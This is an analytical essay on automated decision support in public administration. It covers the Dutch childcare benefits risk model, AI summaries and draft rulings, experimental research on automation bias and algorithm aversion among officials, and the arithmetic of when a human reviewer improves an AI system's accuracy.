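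Officers did decide the applications, as the defence says. But an officer who examines a file closely will usually find more grounds for refusal than one who skims it. A tool that directs closer scrutiny to some nationalities can therefore raise their refusal rates, even if every officer applies the same rules.

Some systems automate only favourable decisions. Under the rules for ETIAS, the EU's travel authorisation for visitors who don't need a visa, the system issues the authorisation automatically if its checks produce no hit. If there is a hit, officials in the responsible country decide. Palmiotto describes a similar division in Norway, where the immigration directorate automates positive decisions on family residence and citizenship and leaves the rest to caseworkers. This is a sensible use of officials' time if the main danger is a wrongful refusal.

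Favourable decisions may still fall under Article 22. Palmiotto, following Binns and Veale, points out that the EU's parallel directive on police data refers to "adverse" legal effects, while the GDPR refers to legal effects in general. On that reading, the housing office would need legal authorisation for its 9,000 automatic decisions, and each of those claimants could ask for a person to intervene. The right would help a tenant who had received too little, but only if she knew software had handled her claim.

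People often don't know that an automated tool played a part in their case. Legal Action Group, a British legal charity, discusses a triage tool that the authorities use to pick out marriages for investigation. Since at least the end of 2021, staff have had to review every referral that the tool marks red before deciding whether to investigate. The couple may get only a letter about the investigation, with no sign of the tool's role. Even people who suspect automation may need years to get information about the tool.

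### The Dutch childcare benefits model

The best-documented case of selection going wrong in a benefits office comes from the Netherlands. The Dutch state pays part of parents' childcare costs in advance, up to 96 percent for low-income families, and reclaims the money if it later finds that a family was not entitled to it. During the 2010s the tax authorities did this so harshly that a missing signature on a childcare contract could cost a family all the benefits it had received. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes families who lost their homes after demands for tens of thousands of euros. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

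From April 2013 to November 2019, the benefits office ran a "risk classification model" every month before it paid out. Developers built the model by comparing past applications that the office had classified as correct or incorrect. For each new application or change, the model assigned points for several dozen risk factors and added them up. One factor was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and applicants without Dutch citizenship got a higher score. The office approved low-scoring applications automatically and sent the highest-scoring ones to officials. According to Amnesty International, which relies here on the Dutch privacy regulator's investigation, the officials got no information about why an application had a high score.

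In its December 2024 study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* ("Results of the study into the consequences of manual processing"), the benefits agency stresses that the model did not itself decide whether anyone was entitled to a benefit. When the model selected an application, an official checked it against the law and then decided. For those applications, the model was decision support with a human in the loop, but the low-scoring applications went through without an official's decision.

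Over the years the model selected almost 93,000 applications, about 26,000 for childcare benefit and 67,000 for rent benefit. An April 2022 analysis, summarised in the study, found that the model often selected applications from single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality. It traced this partly to a second indicator, "age BSN", based on the Dutch citizen service number. Immigrants tend to receive that number later in life than people born in the country, which probably explains the effect.

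*De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 report by the privacy regulator Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, concluded that the use of nationality in the model was unlawful and discriminatory. The benefits office did not need nationality data, because a less intrusive method was available, and the office had no objective justification for treating people differently. The regulator also had trouble establishing the facts. In July 2017 the tax authorities assured it that they did not use nationality to select applicants for extra checks. In April 2019 the director of the benefits office conceded that their earlier statements had been incorrect or incomplete. The regulator later imposed fines totalling €2.75 million, partly for the model and partly for other uses of nationality data.

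The government told Amnesty International that recording whether someone was a Dutch citizen did not make nationality a risk factor. Amnesty rejects this defence, which seems to fail because a model that separates Dutch citizens from everyone else distinguishes people by nationality, even if it doesn't separate Turks from Poles.

Officials reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70 percent of the selected applications, far above the 12 percent hit rate in the housing example. These decisions did not prove that the applications contained real errors. The agency was applying the law more strictly than it now considers right, and many benefits ended because the applicant had not replied in full.

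The agency's study includes a sample of 100 childcare claims that officials stopped after the model had selected them. Officials had sent a letter asking for information in 92 of these cases and received no complete reply in 88. They sent a reminder in only six of the 88. In some work processes, the agency stopped the benefit at the same time as it sent the reminder, although the law allowed this only after the new deadline. In such cases, officials making the "human decision" recorded that a family had not fully replied, and made little judgment about whether it was entitled to the money.

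Accounts differ on what the families knew. Amnesty International reports that parents who asked what was wrong or missing often got no answer. The agency's reviewers judged that 441 of 448 sampled letters about childcare benefit stated clearly which information was needed. Both can be true, because a letter can list the documents a parent must send without telling her what the office suspects. The official who sent it did not know why the model had selected her either.

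The agency studied whether officials treated applicants selected by the model more harshly than others. Staff compared 1,200 files the model had selected with 1,200 the office had chosen for review in other ways, for instance because the benefit was large. They found no sign of harsher treatment. Officials even phoned the applicant or a third party more often in the model's cases, 140 times compared with 83. Two outside professors checked the design and results. The comparison group for rent benefit turned out to be unsuitable.

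This finding doesn't show that the model is unbiased, because officials can treat all selected applicants equally even if the model selects too many from one group. Suppose two groups each have 10,000 applicants, and 10 percent of the applications in each group contain errors. The office picks 1,000 people at random from the first group and 500 from the second, and officials review all the selected files with the same care. If they catch every error, they will correct about 100 applications in the first group and 50 in the second. Someone who retrains a model on these corrections without accounting for the number of checks will conclude that the first group makes twice as many mistakes.

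The reviewers also found no reference to nationality in any of the sampled files. This is reassuring about the officials, but it also shows why they were a poor safeguard against this form of discrimination. An official could handle every file correctly without learning that the model had selected some of the applicants because of their nationality. To notice the pattern, she would have needed to see the scores, the factors behind them and the people the model had let through.

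Being selected once could also lead to further reviews. After a review, an official could mark an applicant for "deviating treatment", which sent every later application or change to an official. Officials used this mark in 233 of 600 sampled childcare cases selected by the model and in 186 of 600 from the comparison group. Their instructions did not make clear when to use it. However, the study found that the later reviews seldom led to new requests for evidence.

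Amnesty International says the agency suspended payments to families selected for review. The agency says it delayed payment only for new applications and kept paying existing recipients the old amount until the review ended. The difference may not have mattered much to new applicants who had just started paying for childcare, because their payments were held up in both accounts.

The model was only one part of the scandal. Amnesty International does not attribute all the harm to it and describes cases in which officials chose the targets themselves. For instance, after a fraud alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals, officials investigated all 6,047 applicants of that nationality. Of the more than 80,000 people whom the model selected, the authorities have recognised about 5,500 as victims of the wider scandal. This figure doesn't measure how many of them the model harmed, because the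 agency did not reassess the individual files.

A parliamentary inquiry that reported in 2024 was more critical than the agency. According to the study's summary, the inquiry found that the model lacked statistically relevant risk indicators and any correction for bias, and that its use led to unequal treatment and stigmatised people. The inquiry also objected that the authorities had designed the model to find applications with a high chance of error but used it as if it found fraud. An official who saw only that a file was high-risk could easily make the same mistake.

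The agency still considers some form of risk selection necessary because it receives too many applications and changes to check them all by hand. It says officials must always assess the selected applications manually, a safeguard that was also in place throughout the old model's use. Risk selection remains controversial in the Netherlands, where NL Times (2026) reported in May that a commission had called for a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination.

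### Summaries and drafts from language models

Generative AI, the kind that produces text, mostly affects the last two rows of the table. A caseworker recognizes a figure like 0.71 as a calculation, but a summary of a file looks like notes a colleague might have written, and she may read it instead of the file.

For *Fault Lines* (2026), Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues interviewed 17 people who work on AI in the British public sector, mainly about local councils and support for children with special educational needs. One interviewee described a near miss in which a social worker used Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, to summarise an assessment, and the summary "called out something completely different". The interviewee said that if the social worker had not read it, the person concerned might not have received the right care plan.

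This is one second-hand account, not evidence of how often such errors happen. The correction depended on the social worker reading the summary and knowing enough about the assessment to see that the two didn't match. A manager who received only the summary and had to approve a care plan based on it would have had nothing to check the summary against.

Omissions are harder to catch than the error in this case. A reader who remembers the file can spot a false statement, but to find what a summary has left out, she has to reread the original, which takes up most of the time the summary was supposed to save. A council that promises a full human check may therefore be overstating the hours it saves.

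Councils may not know which documents have passed through a language model, so the official who signs a decision can be relying on a summary without knowing it. Several interviewees told Lyu and colleagues that staff secretly use ChatGPT and paste case notes into it, against the rules. At one council, ChatGPT traffic grew by more than a thousand users a month. The interviews also suggest that councils rarely consider error rates or near misses when they measure how well AI is working.

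Nevada's system for unemployment appeals goes further than summarizing. A worker who has lost a claim for unemployment benefits can appeal to a referee, who holds a hearing and rules on the case. AI drafts the ruling from the hearing record, and the referee reviews and signs it.

Somebody has to decide which testimony matters and whom to believe before the worker's and employer's statements and documents can be turned into a ruling with findings of fact and legal reasons. Suppose a warehouse worker testified that he missed two shifts because his supervisor had told him by phone to stay at home. If the draft says only that he "was absent without documented permission", the sentence is accurate but leaves out his explanation, and he is very likely to lose.

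A referee who conducted the hearing herself is much better placed than the manager with the care plan, because she heard the worker mention the phone call and may notice that it is missing. Her advantage shrinks as days pass and she conducts other hearings, and a colleague who takes over the file does not have it.

A mistake at this stage is also hard to correct later. The appeal is meant to let the worker correct errors in the first decision, and American courts that review an agency's ruling usually defer to its findings of fact. If those findings omit the phone call, a judge may never consider it. An auditor who read only the signed rulings could miss it too. To see what the referee had changed and what she had missed, the auditor would need to compare the recording of the hearing, the AI's draft and the final text.

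## How officials respond to a machine's advice

How much a Nevada referee trusts a draft ruling affects whether she notices that it omits the worker's phone call. Psychologists first studied this kind of trust in cockpits. They call it automation bias when people defer to an automated output without looking for evidence against it, or despite such evidence. The resulting mistakes can be errors of omission or commission.

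A person makes an omission error when she misses a problem because the system gave no alert. Suppose the cleaner's file contains a letter from her landlord about a lower rent. The housing office's software compares only income records, so it raises no flag, and a caseworker who has come to rely on flags pays the old amount. A person makes a commission error when she follows wrong advice despite the evidence against it, for example when a caseworker sees "holiday pay" on the payslip and still accepts the advice to "hold payment".

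Agencies can trace commission errors more easily than omission errors, because the file contains a recommendation and a matching decision that an auditor can compare with the payslip. When an official makes an omission error, the file records no action.

### The cockpit experiments

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the founding experiment. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), 80 student volunteers used a basic flight simulator. Half had only the flight instruments, while the other half also had a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended what to do. The computer was very reliable but not perfect.

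Aviation Today reports that the students aided by a computer had a much lower response rate than those who relied on the instruments alone, even though both groups could read the same instruments. The experiment shows that adding a computer can make people worse at a task they could already do. It doesn't show that people are generally better off without automation, because an aid that is usually right may prevent more errors than it causes.

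Professional pilots make errors similar to those of students in a simulator, who have little at stake. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had pilots of modern, screen-based aircraft fly automated scenarios with opportunities for both kinds of error. Telling some pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who felt accountable, whatever they had been told, were more likely to check the automation against other instruments and made fewer errors. That finding came from a later analysis of the data, and these pilots may simply have been more careful.

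Some pilots also remembered seeing signals that had not been there. They had expected the signals and mentioned them when explaining their decisions. A caseworker explaining a hold a month later could make the same mistake and sincerely cite a document she never opened.

In their 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey attribute such errors to how people divide their attention. They define complacency as monitoring an automated system too little, and it appears mainly when a person has several tasks at once. If the automated task rarely goes wrong, she gives her attention to the others. She can also look at information without taking it in, as when a caseworker opens the payslip and reads the total but misses the line that explains it. Parasuraman and Manzey found these problems in experts as well as novices.

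On this account, an official can have sensible reasons to defer to a system. Suppose the software misses a relevant document in one file out of 200. A caseworker who rereads every unflagged file will find nothing 199 times out of 200, while claimants with flagged files wait. Skipping the rereading is a reasonable use of her time, but it means that one claimant in 200 gets the wrong amount.

Alberdi et al. (2009) criticise the term "over-reliance" because it lumps together several mechanisms that can make people miss a problem that an alerting system has missed. Organisations that blame only over-reliance tend to respond with training or new procedures, which address only some of the causes.

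### A teacher's contract

Automation bias might not affect caseworkers as it affects pilots, because a pilot monitors many instruments continuously while a caseworker decides one claim after another. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three experiments in the Netherlands that tested whether the bias also occurs in administrative decisions.

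Participants played school board members who could keep only two of three new teachers. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation by a human resources officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted her future performance. Half were told that an algorithm had produced the score, and half that consultants had. Both groups were told that the score was 95 percent accurate.

The teacher with the lowest score, a 4, never had the worst written evaluation and often had the best, so a participant who chose not to renew her contract was following the score against the written evidence. If people defer to machines in particular, more participants should make that choice when they think the score comes from an algorithm.

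| Study | Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, February 2020 | 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 2, March 2020 | 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 3, February 2021 | 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

Neither of the small differences among citizens was statistically significant. The civil servants followed the algorithm significantly less often than they followed the consultants. The citizens were lay people, but they were more realistic decision-makers than the lay people in most such experiments, because parents and other volunteers sit on Dutch school boards.

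The comparison with consultants is the best feature of the design. If officials trust a consultant's number as much as a computer's, replacing the computer with a consultant will not make them more critical. But the comparison measures only the difference between the sources, not how much officials defer to either. If 70 percent of participants in both groups had followed the score, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc would still have found no automation bias by their test, although most participants would have dismissed a teacher because of a number that her written evaluation contradicted.

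Agreement with the score was low in both groups, which speaks against blind deference. Even that low figure is hard to interpret, because no group saw the written evaluations alone, and some participants might have picked the same teacher without any score. In the algorithm group of study 1, 11.5 percent dismissed the teacher with the lowest score, but 11.2 percent dismissed the teacher whom neither the score nor the written evaluations ranked last, so some of what looks like deference may be inattention or personal preference.

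The design also put the contrary evidence in the same table as the score, whereas a caseworker may have to open an image file to find it. Participants had only one decision to make, with no queue of cases waiting. The experiments therefore tested a commission error under favourable conditions, and they did not test omission errors.

The scenario also had no right answer. A participant who believed the claim of 95 percent accuracy had a good reason to follow the score, yet about four in five citizens instead dismissed the teacher with the worst written evaluation. This could be healthy independence or a failure to use good advice.

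Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the cockpit results differ because pilots have long worked with reliable automation, while most participants in their own experiments had little experience with algorithms. If so, officials may become more deferential as they get used to systems that usually work. The experiments could not test this because each participant made only one decision.

### Advice that fits a stereotype

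People may also follow a system's advice more readily when it fits their prior beliefs or stereotypes, a pattern called selective adherence. An office where this is common can override advice at a reasonable rate and still treat one group worse than another.

Study 2 tested this by varying the surname of the teacher with the lowest score. Some participants saw a typical Dutch surname, and others saw El Amrani, a common surname among Dutch people of Moroccan background. Among the 792 participants of Dutch descent, 8.6 percent followed the low score when the teacher had the Dutch surname and 12.3 percent did when she was called El Amrani.

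That is about 35 of 409 people against 47 of 383. The difference is significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.042), which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc could justify because they had predicted its direction. A two-sided test gives p = 0.083, above the usual limit of 0.05. The difference was also no longer significant when they excluded participants who had not read the task properly, though this reduced the sample.

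The case against algorithms is weaker still when the results are split by the source of the advice. When participants thought consultants had produced the score, they followed it in 6.2 percent of cases for the Dutch name and 12.9 percent for El Amrani. When they thought an algorithm had produced it, the figures were 10.6 and 11.6 percent. Nearly all of the difference between the names comes from the consultants' advice. The two patterns do not differ significantly, so the study can't establish that algorithms reduce the bias, but it offers little direct evidence of selective adherence to an algorithm.

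The civil servants in study 3 did the opposite, following the low score in 8.3 percent of cases for the Dutch name and 5.0 percent for El Amrani. They answered the survey in February 2021, weeks after the childcare benefits scandal had brought down the Dutch cabinet, and a third of them named that case when asked for an example of government algorithms. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made them more alert to discrimination. The civil servants may also have wanted to look fair in a survey from a panel with links to the government. The study cannot separate these explanations, and even if the scandal changed behaviour, the effect may have faded since.

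Evidence from real decisions is scarcer, but some comes from Kentucky, where a 2011 reform made judges consult a risk score before deciding whether to release defendants awaiting trial. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc summarise a 2018 study of the court records by the legal scholar Megan Stevenson. Judges released more people at first, but the increase almost disappeared within a few years. They were also more likely to accept a low score for a white defendant and to override a similar score for a Black defendant. The defendants may, however, have differed in ways the judges knew about and the researcher did not. Ben Green and Yiling Chen avoided this problem by running experiments with lay people in the judge's role. Participants likewise followed the algorithm more when it rated a Black defendant as high-risk or a white defendant as low-risk.

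### Police officers and escape routes

A prior belief can also be professional knowledge. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Just like I thought*, gave 124 Dutch police officers up to three short scenarios: a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. A mock AI system, modelled on one the Dutch police were developing, predicted how the offenders would flee and recommended which of two places the officer should go to.

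Interviews with other officers had established which of two places experienced police would choose. After a cash machine robbery, for instance, they would choose the place near the motorway, because offenders usually escape that way in a fast car. The system recommended the experienced officers' choice to some participants and the other place to the rest. Some participants also got a one-sentence explanation.

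Officers trusted the recommendation more when it fitted their judgment. When no explanation was given, trust averaged 5.26 on a seven-point scale for recommendations that fitted and 4.73 for those that did not. Officers who trusted a recommendation more were more likely to follow it. Explanations had no significant effect on trust.

Selten and colleagues conclude that police officers do not trust AI blindly and follow it when it confirms what they already thought. Their data support a milder version of this claim. Officers' trust scores were above the middle of the scale even for recommendations that went against their judgment. Each additional point of trust raised the odds of following the advice by only about 28 percent, so the difference in trust between advice that matched their judgment and advice that did not would by itself change few decisions.

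An officer who would have driven to the motorway anyway is hardly deferring by following advice to go there. To measure deference, a researcher has to know what each person would have done without the advice. The experiment included a group that received no recommendation, but Selten and colleagues left it out of their analysis because they could not use it to test any of their hypotheses.

An officer who rejects advice that looks wrong to her will catch some of the system's errors, but when she is mistaken or prejudiced, she will also reject advice that could have corrected her. A government that buys a fair system to counter biased officials is therefore relying on them to accept its advice in the cases where they are least inclined to.

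### Fair and discriminatory advice

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, tested that hope directly in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025). The participants were 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy. They were not public officials, but many were used to choosing among applicants, and over half often used decision-support systems at work.

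The applicants were 528 real people who, some months earlier, had added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they received a loan and decided how much of it to repay. The human resources staff had to "hire" people who had solved many sums, and the bankers had to "lend" to people who had repaid a lot. Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times, based on gender, age, nationality, education, income and an interview score, and earned more if the chosen applicant had done well.

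A third of the professionals decided without help. Another third saw grades from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw grades from a "generic" system that used both and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser degree, Germans. Participants learned from the instructions which system they had, and users of the generic one read a warning that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

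The professionals hardly used the advice. Even when the system graded one applicant far above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, while chance would give 50 percent. They followed the fair system no more often than the generic one and, despite the warning, rated both as equally fair.

EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision making* (2024) reports that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". A later post by the same team, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), which is the Centre's own summary, reports that overseers are just as likely to follow an AI system whether or not its developers built it to be fair. That is correct, but a reader could easily take it to mean that people follow both kinds of system.

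Even so, the advice had some effect on whom the professionals chose. Without AI, they slightly favoured women. With the fair system this preference disappeared, and with the generic system it became a preference for men. The generic system also led them to discriminate against Italians. The separate grades for gender influenced choices only marginally, while the grades for nationality had a clearer effect. But small effects in the same direction can add up over many decisions, even if nobody feels that they are obeying a machine.

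The professionals' own preferences also mattered. Germans tended to prefer German applicants, and Italians preferred Italians. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper by Gaudeul and colleagues on the same experiment, concludes that participants overrode the fair system to favour the candidates they liked, and followed the generic one more often when it agreed with them. This suggests selective adherence, but the paper also reports that personal preferences influenced choices equally strongly with the fair system, the generic system and no system. The simplest reading is that the advice neither restrained nor strengthened the preferences people brought to the task.

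This result is awkward for the human-centric principle because a reviewer can ignore most of a system's advice and still fail to remove its bias, if her reasons for overriding it are unrelated to the bias. A possible cause is that the 13 professionals in the follow-up interviews generally put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override. The interviewees were volunteers, and officials who work under equality law might answer differently.

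### Ignoring good advice

Algorithm aversion means rejecting an algorithm's advice even though it is better than one's own judgment. The classic experiments are in *Algorithm Aversion*, by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2015). Participants had to forecast outcomes such as the success of business students, and could tie their pay to the forecasts of a statistical model or a human. Those who had first watched the model perform and make mistakes were less likely to choose it. This held even for many who had seen the model do better than the human.

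People seem to forgive a person's mistake more easily than a machine's, perhaps because they expect the person to learn from it. A failure also tends to lower trust in an automated aid more than a period of good performance raises it.

Losing some trust after an error is reasonable. A caseworker who discovers that the software has mistaken holiday pay for regular income should check the payslip the next time it flags a summer month. But she would be wrong to distrust all its recommendations. Suppose the software recommends 50 holds, and five are wrong because of holiday pay. If she releases all 50, she helps five claimants but pays out on 45 claims that she should have held. If she checks the summer payslips instead, she can release only the five, with little extra work.

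Officials may also distrust algorithms because of an error they have only heard about. The civil servants in the school-board experiment had never used the fictional scoring system, but many knew about a notorious failure of another one. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, the figures were 6.9 percent for the algorithm and 8.8 percent for the consultants, a smaller difference that was no longer statistically significant. This fits Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's view that the notorious failure caused the distrust, but does not prove it, because people who follow news about algorithms may differ from others in other ways.

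The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment received no feedback on whether a recommendation had been right, so the systems' errors cannot explain why they ignored the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues nevertheless call the behaviour algorithm aversion. Overconfidence may be a better description, because people who don't know that they are guessing have little reason to take advice. On average, participants rated their confidence in their choices at 3.3 on a four-point scale, although without AI they picked applicants no better than chance.

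### Direct answers from a chatbot

In all these experiments with officials and professionals, the advice was a score, a set of grades or a place on a map. A chatbot gives its advice in sentences and can explain how to solve a problem as well as give the answer. *The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration* (Spatola, 2024) tested whether it matters which of these the chatbot provides, comparing one that gave only instructions, one that gave only answers and one that gave both.

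For the cleaner's claim, an instruction might be "check whether the June figure includes one-off payments", and an answer might be "hold payment". The caseworker has to open the payslip to follow the instruction, but she can act on the answer at once.

In the Tech Policy Press essay *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop*, Spatola reports that formats designed for immediate efficiency, especially direct answers, were associated with growing reliance. This reliance becomes dangerous if the system later gives wrong guidance. Someone who has copied 50 correct answers has good reason to expect the next one to be correct, and has had no practice in the steps that would reveal an error.

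The study covers chatbot users in general, so applying it to caseworkers is an inference. Unlike the school-board experiments, it followed people over repeated use. People who have relied on AI for one task also seem more likely to rely on it for the next, and they tend to overestimate the time it saves them.

Spatola also reports that in his earlier experiments, human expertise influenced people's decisions more than algorithmic expertise did. This agrees with the behaviour of the Dutch civil servants and goes against the idea that people find computers uniquely persuasive. However, when an official pastes a chatbot's paragraph into a file note, the note doesn't show that a chatbot wrote it, and a colleague who reads it later may give it as much weight as a person's judgment.

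### When officials are more likely to defer

Prior belief is the influence best supported by these studies. It affected the police officers' trust and the professionals' choice of applicants, and probably some of the Kentucky judges' decisions. An official who already suspects a claimant will find a recommendation to "hold payment" plausible. Officials commonly have no opinion about a new claimant, which leaves them with nothing of their own to weigh against the recommendation.

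People may defer more to a machine's advice when they find it hard to check the answer themselves, but this does not explain every result. In the school-board experiments, the contrary evidence was easy to read and few people followed the score. Mammograms are hard to read, and *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 2023) found that wrong suggestions from a supposed AI system made radiologists less accurate at every level of experience, with the least experienced the most likely to follow them. Picking good applicants was also hard, yet the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment ignored the advice. The difference may be that radiologists know when an image is ambiguous, whereas the professionals did not notice how little they could predict.

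People's stated views about difficulty also differ from what the radiologists did. The professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed were more willing to accept AI support for trivial decisions than for important ones. They were willing to let AI analyse data, less willing to let it guide a decision and least willing to let it judge "soft" qualities, such as performance in an interview. If officials feel the same way, they will be most sceptical of a system that rates a parent's credibility and least sceptical of one that adds up her income, where a mistake such as the one over holiday pay can easily go unnoticed.

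Of the influences on how officials respond, an agency can change the form of the advice most directly. The usual proposal is to add an explanation, but the results are discouraging. In the escape-route experiment, explanations did not change how much the police officers trusted the system. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025), a study of predictive policing, tested text explanations, image explanations and both together on retired police officers and lay people. The combination increased the retired officers' trust but did not improve decisions, and no version helped people to trust the system only as far as it deserved. An explanation may give an official another reason to agree. Spatola's results suggest that whether the official has to do part of the work before reaching an answer matters more than whether the advice includes an explanation.

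Experience of a system's errors can raise or lower officials' trust in it, and officials rarely see a representative sample of those errors. The professionals interviewed for the Joint Research Centre complained that they had no way of learning whether their decisions or the system's recommendations had been right. For a caseworker, the feedback is also one-sided. She may hear from a claimant the day after she wrongly holds a payment, but may never find out that she wrongly released one. Similarly, a refused visa applicant who would have gone home on time cannot prove it to the officer who refused him. An official may therefore distrust a system because of the few errors that people complain about, and keep trusting it in cases where nobody is in a position to complain.

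## Whether an official with AI decides better than either alone

An official's review can make an AI system's decisions better or worse overall, because she may trust the system too much and leave its errors in place, or trust it too little and add errors of her own. For a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to hold or release a payment, the result depends on three numbers.

### Corrections and false overrides

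Let p be the share of the system's outputs that are right. The correction rate, c, is the share of its wrong outputs that the official puts right, and the false-override rate, h, is the share of its right outputs that she wrongly changes. After her review, the right decisions consist of the right outputs she left alone, p(1 − h), and the wrong ones she corrected, (1 − p)c:

final accuracy = p(1 − h) + (1 − p)c = p + (1 − p)c − ph

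She improves on the system only if she corrects more outputs than she spoils, which requires (1 − p)c > ph, or equivalently h < c(1 − p)/p.

Suppose a housing office's system is right about 900 of 1,000 claims. Caseworkers fix 30 percent of its errors and wrongly change 5 percent of its correct outputs. They therefore fix 30 claims and get 45 wrong that the system had right, so accuracy falls from 90 to 88.5 percent. Accuracy falls because the 5 percent rate applies to nine times as many claims as the 30 percent rate.

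With c fixed at 30 percent, the table shows the value of h at which the caseworkers' review makes no difference to accuracy. Above that value, the review lowers accuracy.

| System's accuracy (p) | Errors in 1,000 claims | Errors corrected | Right outputs spoiled at break-even | Break-even h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 60 | 60 of 800 | 7.5% |
| 90% | 100 | 30 | 30 of 900 | 3.3% |
| 95% | 50 | 15 | 15 of 950 | 1.6% |
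| 99% | 10 | 3 | 3 of 990 | 0.3% |

If caseworkers still changed 5 percent of the right outputs of a system that is 99 percent accurate, they would introduce about 50 errors per 1,000 claims and correct three, lowering accuracy to about 94 percent. The few errors such a system makes are also likely to be hard to spot in the file, so c may fall as p rises.

Put another way, officials help if more than half of their overrides are right. In the first example, only 30 of 75 were.

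A high correction rate alone is weak evidence that an official improves decisions. A caseworker who ignores the system and judges 80 percent of claims correctly, regardless of whether the system is right, will correct 80 percent of its errors but also change 20 percent of its correct outputs. If the system is 90 percent accurate, she corrects 80 errors in 1,000 claims and introduces 180, which lowers accuracy to her own 80 percent.

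The relevant p is the system's accuracy on the claims that officials review. In the earlier example of an office with 10,000 claims, the system was wrong about 200, including 120 of the 1,000 it sent to caseworkers. Its accuracy was 98 percent overall but only 88 percent on the claims it sent. If caseworkers catch half the errors in those claims, they can wrongly change almost 7 percent of the correct outputs before they add more errors than they remove. If they reviewed all 10,000 claims and still caught half the errors, the limit would be about 1 percent.

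The formula also treats all errors as equally bad. Suppose the 30 claims that caseworkers corrected were all wrongful holds, and the 45 they wrongly changed were all justified holds. If a wrongful hold does €500 of harm and an overpayment costs €100, the caseworkers prevented €15,000 of harm at a cost of €4,500, even though they made the office less accurate.

Whether the combination counts as a success depends on what it is compared with. If the caseworkers alone would get 80 percent of claims right, then getting 88.5 percent right with the system is a clear improvement, which is called augmentation. But the system alone would have reached 90 percent, so there is no synergy, which requires the combination to beat both the caseworkers alone and the system alone.

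### What experiments have found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured how well people alone, AI alone and the two together performed. To compare tasks scored in different ways, the paper uses Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

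People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64). If scores follow a normal curve, the average person with AI outperformed about 74 percent of those without it. But the combination did worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.23). For decision tasks, in which people chose from a fixed set of options, g was −0.27. For tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, it was +0.19, but this estimate came from only 34 results and did not differ significantly from zero.

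Performance depended most on whether people or the AI did the task better alone. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding people lowered performance (g = −0.54). People made the final decision in over 95 percent of the systems, as they do in most government offices.

Two tasks from the same experiment illustrate this. Both had similar participants, the same screen layout and an AI that was 73 percent accurate. In one, people working alone correctly classified 55 percent of hotel reviews as fake or genuine. With the AI they reached 69 percent, four points below the AI alone. By the formula, if they corrected 30 percent of the AI's mistakes, they must also have changed about 17 percent of its right answers to wrong ones.

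In the other task, people identified birds in photographs. They were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the AI, which was right 73 percent of the time alone. They must therefore have corrected at least 63 percent of the AI's mistakes, and more if they overrode any of its right answers.

Thomas Malone suggests an explanation in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*. People who are better than the AI at a task are probably also better at knowing when to trust it. His explanation is plausible but still a hypothesis, because the meta-analysis did not measure how well people judged their own answers.

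Li and Steyvers (2025), in *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making*, present a mathematical model that combines two judges by following whichever is more likely to be right in each case. The accuracy of the combined decisions depends on each judge's own accuracy and on how reliably each is more confident in right answers than in wrong ones.

An agency that buys the more accurate of two AI systems can end up with the less accurate combination of official and AI. Suppose an official is right 75 percent of the time and equally sure of every answer. System A is also right 75 percent of the time, and in 92 percent of comparisons between one of its right answers and one of its wrong answers, it assigns higher confidence to the right one. System B is right 80 percent of the time, but it assigns higher confidence to the right answer in only 64 percent of comparisons.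 By Li and Steyvers's formula, the official's combined accuracy is about 88 percent with system A and about 81 percent with system B.

These figures apply when a statistical rule chooses whether to follow the official or the AI. An official who makes that choice herself will usually do worse, because she has to guess how far to trust each answer. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither showing people the AI's confidence nor giving them explanations made a significant difference on average.

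Only three of the 106 experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. They produced four results, which averaged +0.22 but were too few to rule out chance. The negative average for decision tasks therefore comes mostly from one arrangement, in which the AI gives a complete answer and a person then gives another.

Results also varied widely between experiments, so the average of −0.23 is a poor forecast for any particular office. Some evidence suggests that journals preferred studies in which AI helped people, which would make the 0.64 too high. The −0.23 comes from comparing the person and AI together with whichever turned out to be better alone, and an agency rarely knows beforehand which that will be. Still, the finding is strong evidence against assuming that a person and an AI together must do better than either alone.

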